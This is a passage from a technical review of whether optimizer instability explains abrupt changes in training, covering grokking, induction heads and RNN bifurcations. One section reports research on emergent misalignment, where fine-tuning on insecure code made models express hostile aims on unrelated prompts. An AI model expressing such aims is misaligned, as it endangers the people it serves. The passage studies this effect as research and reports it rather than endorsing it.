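One explanation involves weight decay. Once the network has memorized its examples, the gradient of the loss is tiny, and each step mainly multiplies the weights by 1 − ηγ, where γ is the decay strength. *First-Passage Prediction of Grokking Delay* (2026) uses this shrinkage to derive an upper bound on the delay. If the network generalizes once the overall size of its weights has fallen from N₀ to N_c, the wait is about

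ln(N₀/N_c) / (ηγ) steps

In training time, this is ln(N₀/N_c)/γ, which does not depend on η. With η = 0.001 and γ = 1, the multiplier is 0.999, far from the value of −1 at which a flip occurs.

In *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking*, Boursier, Pesme and Dragomir (2025) prove that gradient flow with weak weight decay has two phases. The weights first follow the path they would take without weight decay, until they reach a surface of solutions. After a time of order 1/γ, where γ is the strength of the weight decay, they drift along this surface toward smaller weights. Gradient flow is the limit of gradient descent with infinitely small steps, so the delay doesn't require large steps.

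*The Geometry of Grokking* (2025) illustrates the drift with a linear model that learns to add three numbers from one example. The inputs are 1, 1 and 1, and the answer is 3, so any three weights that sum to 3 fit the example. Only the weights (1, 1, 1) add other numbers correctly, and they are the smallest solution. With the loss ½(w₁ + w₂ + w₃ − 3)², the error in the sum shrinks at a rate of about 3, while the differences among the weights shrink at the rate γ. At γ = 0.01, the model learns to add about 300 times more slowly than it fits its example.

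This toy model improves gradually, so it explains the delay better than the abruptness. Part of the abruptness comes from measuring accuracy, which depends only on whether the highest-scoring answer is correct. In the networks that Nanda and others analyzed in 2023, finer measures of progress improved smoothly before the jump in accuracy.

#### Holding the weights at a fixed size

*The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale* (Truong, Doan et al., 2026) tested the role of weight size in a two-layer network trained with full-batch AdamW on addition modulo p. The weight norm, the square root of the sum of squared weights, rose during memorization and then fell. At strong weight decay, the norm at the moment of grokking was 48.9, 48.7 and 49.1 at learning rates spanning a factor of ten. The number of steps to grokking changed sevenfold across these learning rates, rather than the tenfold expected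 if it were inversely proportional to the learning rate. Training time to grokking, measured as steps times learning rate, therefore varied by a factor of only about 1.4.

This result is consistent with a process that depends on training time. However, the researchers tracked accuracy, the weight norm and the structure of the embeddings but not sharpness, so the comparison does not show that the runs stayed below the edge of stability.

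They then rescaled the weights after every step to hold the norm at a chosen multiple ρ of its natural value at grokking. The network grokked at every norm they chose and took time proportional to e^(αρ), where α was about 7.5 for four different values of p. Holding the norm 10% higher roughly doubled the delay. Changing the learning rate had a smaller effect, about a factor of two.

A smooth law like this is evidence against a critical norm at which the network switches from one regime to the other. A run that seems unable to grok at a high norm may just be too short. The exponential law overestimates the delay's growth at norms more than about 25% above the natural value. Layer normalization, which rescales the signals between layers, also changes the effect, because the size of the weights then no longer determines the size of the outputs.

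Weight size also cannot be the whole explanation. Truong and colleagues cite Golechha, who found grokking without weight decay while the weight norm was growing. They also cite Lyle and others, who attribute the transition to an effective learning rate, which measures the size of the updates relative to the size of the weights. In that account, the step size influences when a network groks, but the optimizer need not be unstable.

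#### Damping the spikes

Thilak and others found in 2022 that, with adaptive optimizers, late generalization (grokking) coincides with growing weights and loss spikes, which they called slingshots. This gave good reason to suspect that instability causes grokking. If it does, damping the spikes should delay grokking.

Itin tried this with a one-layer transformer on addition modulo 113, using 30% of the pairs for training, full batches and 50,000 steps. Itin compared AdamW with four variants that limit large steps: ordinary gradient clipping, the VRAdam optimizer, and two settings of the rule s + s² = z. The table gives medians over three seeds, and the spike size is the largest training loss at least 1,000 steps after memorization.

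| Optimizer | Largest loss after memorization | Steps to grokking |
|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 0.57 | 14,600 |
| AdamW with gradient clipping | 0.14 | 18,400 |
| VRAdam | 0.45 | 15,500 |
| s + s² = z, strong damping | 0.13 | 15,600 |
| s + s² = z, weak damping | 0.33 | 13,100 |

Two of the methods cut the median spike size about fourfold, but the time to grokking stayed within the range seen across seeds with AdamW alone. Runs with larger spikes before grokking tended to grok later, partly because a longer wait leaves more time for a large spike to occur. Without weight decay, the loss reached 546 in one run, but none of the 15 runs grokked.

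Large spikes were therefore not sufficient for grokking in this task, and reducing them did not consistently delay it. With three seeds per method, the experiment could have missed a moderate effect. It also tested only spikes, not the edge of stability as a whole, because an optimizer can stay at its stability limit while damping keeps the oscillation small.

### Induction heads

An induction head is an attention circuit that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts that the token that came after it will follow again. In 2022, Olsson and others linked the formation of these heads to a sudden improvement in how well language models use patterns in their context.

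*Phase Transitions in the Output Distribution of Large Language Models* (2024) starts from such observations and uses statistical methods from physics to detect where a model's output distribution changes quickly as a control parameter varies. The methods require little prior knowledge of what to look for. One of the three control parameters is the training epoch.

A rapid change at a particular epoch can show when a transition happened, but it does not identify the cause. Unlike the learning rate η, training time is not a parameter of the optimizer's map. Every process that occurs during training changes with time, including an escape from a saddle that involves no loss of stability. The timing of a change therefore meets none of the four criteria on its own.

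If induction heads form by escape from a saddle, they should appear at about the same training time at every small learning rate, and later when the relevant weights start out smaller. If they instead need an optimizer instability, they should appear late or not at all when the sharpness stays below the threshold. Small attention models would suit this test because they should need little enough compute to train at such small learning rates.

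### A shift toward misalignment during fine-tuning

Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model on a narrower dataset. In 2025, Betley and others found that fine-tuning GPT-4o to write insecure code also made it express hostile aims when asked unrelated questions. They named the effect emergent misalignment and compared it with grokking.

Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, followed the effect through training in 12 open models and found it consistently in two. They compared each model with a copy fine-tuned on secure code and scored both on 240 incomplete sentences that did not invite a harmful ending. In one run of DeepSeek-V3.1 (671 billion parameters), the difference between their scores stayed near zero until step 8 of 40 and then grew sharply. By step 8 the model had already learned 93% of the coding task.

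The run had only about eight checkpoints, too few to distinguish a jump from a rise over several steps. The reported onset also depends partly on the number of test answers, because the last safe checkpoint is the last one without a statistically significant difference, and a gradual rise would reach significance earlier with more answers. In Qwen3-235B, the last safe checkpoint was at step 24 with one random seed and at step 12 with another, so the model, task and learning rate would not be enough to predict the onset.

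#### A lower learning rate is also a shorter run

For GPT-4o, whose checkpoints are not available, Schreiber and Goldstein reduced the learning rate to 3% of its original value. This removed 76.5% of the misalignment and preserved 97.7% of the performance on the coding task. The result is consistent with the instability argument, since a lower learning rate raises the stability threshold. But with the same number of steps, it also reduces training time, measured as learning rate times steps, to 3% of the original, which is similar to stopping early. Early stopping avoided the misalignment in the open models without any change in the learning rate.

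Comparing the runs at equal training time, measured as learning rate times number of steps, would separate the explanations. Matching 40 steps at the original rate would take about 1,330 steps at 0.03 times that rate. If the misalignment then appears in full, the low learning rate only delayed it.

Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that a lower training loss went with more misalignment in most of their runs. They then fine-tuned one Qwen model on risky financial advice with 29 schedules that lowered the learning rate smoothly, restarted it or cycled it up and down. None gave a better-aligned model at a similar or lower training loss.

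A cycling learning rate raises and lowers the stability threshold many times. If crossing the threshold caused the misalignment, schedules with different crossings should end with different alignment at the same loss. The evidence is indirect because the comparison used loss and alignment scores without establishing which runs crossed the threshold, and it comes from only one model and one dataset.

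#### Traits that shift at different times

Different kinds of bad behavior appear at different times in training, whereas a single crossing of the instability threshold would most naturally make them appear together. *Emergent Misalignment*, which tracked Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct at every checkpoint, found that during medical fine-tuning the model started to hallucinate early, before it showed malicious behavior. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), insecure code rose above its baseline slightly before broader misalignment did. These timings weaken the case for a single crossing but don't refute it, because one instability could have several effects that appear after different delays.

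The misalignment shift therefore has no named parameter with a calculated threshold and a measured multiplier. But the relevant curvature can be measured. Researchers could use the critical sharpness of Kalra and colleagues to check, with little compute, whether a fine-tuning run is near its stability limit when the model's answers change.

### Bifurcations inside recurrent networks

There is good evidence that bifurcations cause some sudden changes in the behavior of recurrent networks. These bifurcations occur in the dynamics of the trained network, not the optimizer.

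A recurrent network updates an internal state at each item of its input. With its weights fixed, the network is an iterated map on that state, and the weights are the map's parameters. Training changes the weights slowly and can carry the map across a bifurcation. *Bifurcations and loss jumps in RNN training* (Eisenmann, Monfared and colleagues, 2023) credits Doya with first pointing out this possibility in 1992.

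A recurrent network with one state variable and no input shows how instability in the network's own dynamics can disrupt training. Its state follows z → az + h, where a and h are weights and a is between 0 and 1. The state settles at h/(1 − a), and the derivative of this value with respect to a is h/(1 − a)². With h = 1, raising a from 0.9 to 0.99 increases the resting state from 10 to 100 and its sensitivity to a from 100 to 10,000. The resting state grows without bound as a approaches 1, and at a = 1 it no longer exists. Each step multiplies deviations from the resting state by a, so this instability occurs when the multiplier reaches +1, regardless of the learning rate.

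Eisenmann and colleagues prove the general version for recurrent networks with ReLU units. The gradient of the loss becomes infinite when a stable state or cycle moves off to infinity as its multiplier reaches +1. The gradient vanishes when a stable state or cycle collides with a ReLU kink and changes its behavior there. They also wrote a search algorithm that locates the fixed points and cycles of such a network exactly.

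They applied the algorithm to a network with 272 parameters that learned to reproduce the voltage of a rodent brain cell. The training loss jumped several times. At the jump they examined in detail, the network had been producing realistic voltage spikes until it lost its stable behavior in a bifurcation of the first type and its state diverged to minus infinity. In a smaller network with two trainable weights, the loss jumped just as the weights crossed the calculated bifurcation curves.

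An intervention called generalized teacher forcing supports the causal claim. It mixes states inferred from the data into the network's own states during training. Eisenmann and colleagues prove that a strong enough mixture prevents the bifurcation in which the gradient becomes infinite, and in their example the loss curve became smooth. This case meets the criteria well because the parameters are the weights, the multipliers come from the network's equations, and the calculated curves match the jumps.

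The learning rate η does not change where the bifurcation curves lie, but it still influences whether training jumps across them. Gradient flow on the full training loss can never raise that loss, so an upward jump in the loss requires finite steps or noise.

#### A sudden drop without a bifurcation

Dinc, Cirakman and colleagues (2025), in *A ghost mechanism*, describe abrupt learning in which neither the optimizer nor the network has to cross a bifurcation. The network should output 0 until a time T and then switch to 1. In their simplest model, a single state variable κ starts at zero and obeys

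dκ/ds = r + κ²

where s is time within one trial and r is the only weight. When r is negative, κ settles at a fixed point and the output never switches. A fold bifurcation at r = 0 removes the fixed points. When r is slightly above zero, κ still lingers near the place where they were, which Dinc and colleagues call a ghost, and escapes after a time of π/(2√r). Training has to adjust r until this escape time equals T.

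With T = 100, η = 10⁻¹⁰ and the weight r starting at ten times its correct value, the loss dropped abruptly around step 1,500. Because r stayed positive throughout, the network never crossed its fold.

The drop passes the small-step test because it also occurs under gradient flow. While r is too large, the loss is T − π/(2√r), and gradient flow brings r to its correct value after a training time of 1.54 × 10⁻⁷, or about 1,540 steps at η = 10⁻¹⁰ and 15,400 at η = 10⁻¹¹. The loss falls only from 68% to 50% of its maximum in the first 90% of that time, then falls to zero in the last 10%. Learning is abrupt because the loss becomes steeper as r approaches the solution.

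### When the step size decides what a network learns

The optimizer's step size can determine which function a network learns, so a weaker version of the original argument holds without the claim about bifurcations. In the model of threshold neurons, for instance, the network learns to filter noise only above a critical learning rate.

The ghost model provides another example, and here the change happens suddenly within a single run. The slope of the loss reverses abruptly at the correct value of r, so gradient descent keeps jumping from one side to the other. If one jump carries r below a quarter of the correct value, the output never switches during the trial, the gradient is zero, and learning stops for good. Dinc and colleagues calculate that this happens at learning rates above

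η = 3π⁴/(32T⁵)

For T = 100, the limit is about 9 × 10⁻¹⁰, which simulations confirmed. Doubling T lowers the limit by a factor of 32. *Dynamical phases of short-term memory mechanisms in RNNs* (2025) reports that the limit is proportional to 1/T⁴ when the loss is averaged over the trial. A recurrent network with 100 units, trained on the same task at a high learning rate, crossed a fold bifurcation in its own dynamics and did not recover.

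A large step can therefore cause a sudden and permanent change in behavior. In the ghost model, the damage comes from one jump that lands in a flat region, not from the flip at 2/η. The loss has a kink at its minimum, so the weight oscillates there at every learning rate. The change is also a failure to learn, which an oversized step can explain more easily than it can explain the appearance of a new and organized skill.

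Most of the other evidence compares runs at different learning rates. It shows that η can determine the outcome, but it doesn't explain an abrupt change within a run, since η may not have changed at that moment. The change could occur because the sharpness crosses the threshold then. But with a delayed loss of stability, visible oscillation begins some time after the crossing, so a rough coincidence in time is weak evidence for or against this explanation.

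Even a confirmed instability might explain only when a model's behavior changes, not what it changes to. In fine-tuning experiments by Zhang and colleagues, the model's activations on the test questions before fine-tuning predicted 20% to 50% of the variation in alignment scores afterward. The form of the misalignment therefore depends partly on the original model, in ways that a stability threshold doesn't measure.

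A branched run would best support the claim that optimizer instability explains sudden changes in behavior. Shortly before the expected change, one would copy the model, continue one copy at a learning rate low enough to keep it below its instability threshold, and compare the copies at equal training time. Instability would be a serious explanation if behavior changed only in the copy at the edge of stability, larger batches did not remove the difference, and raising the learning rate in the other copy produced the change at the predicted sharpness.
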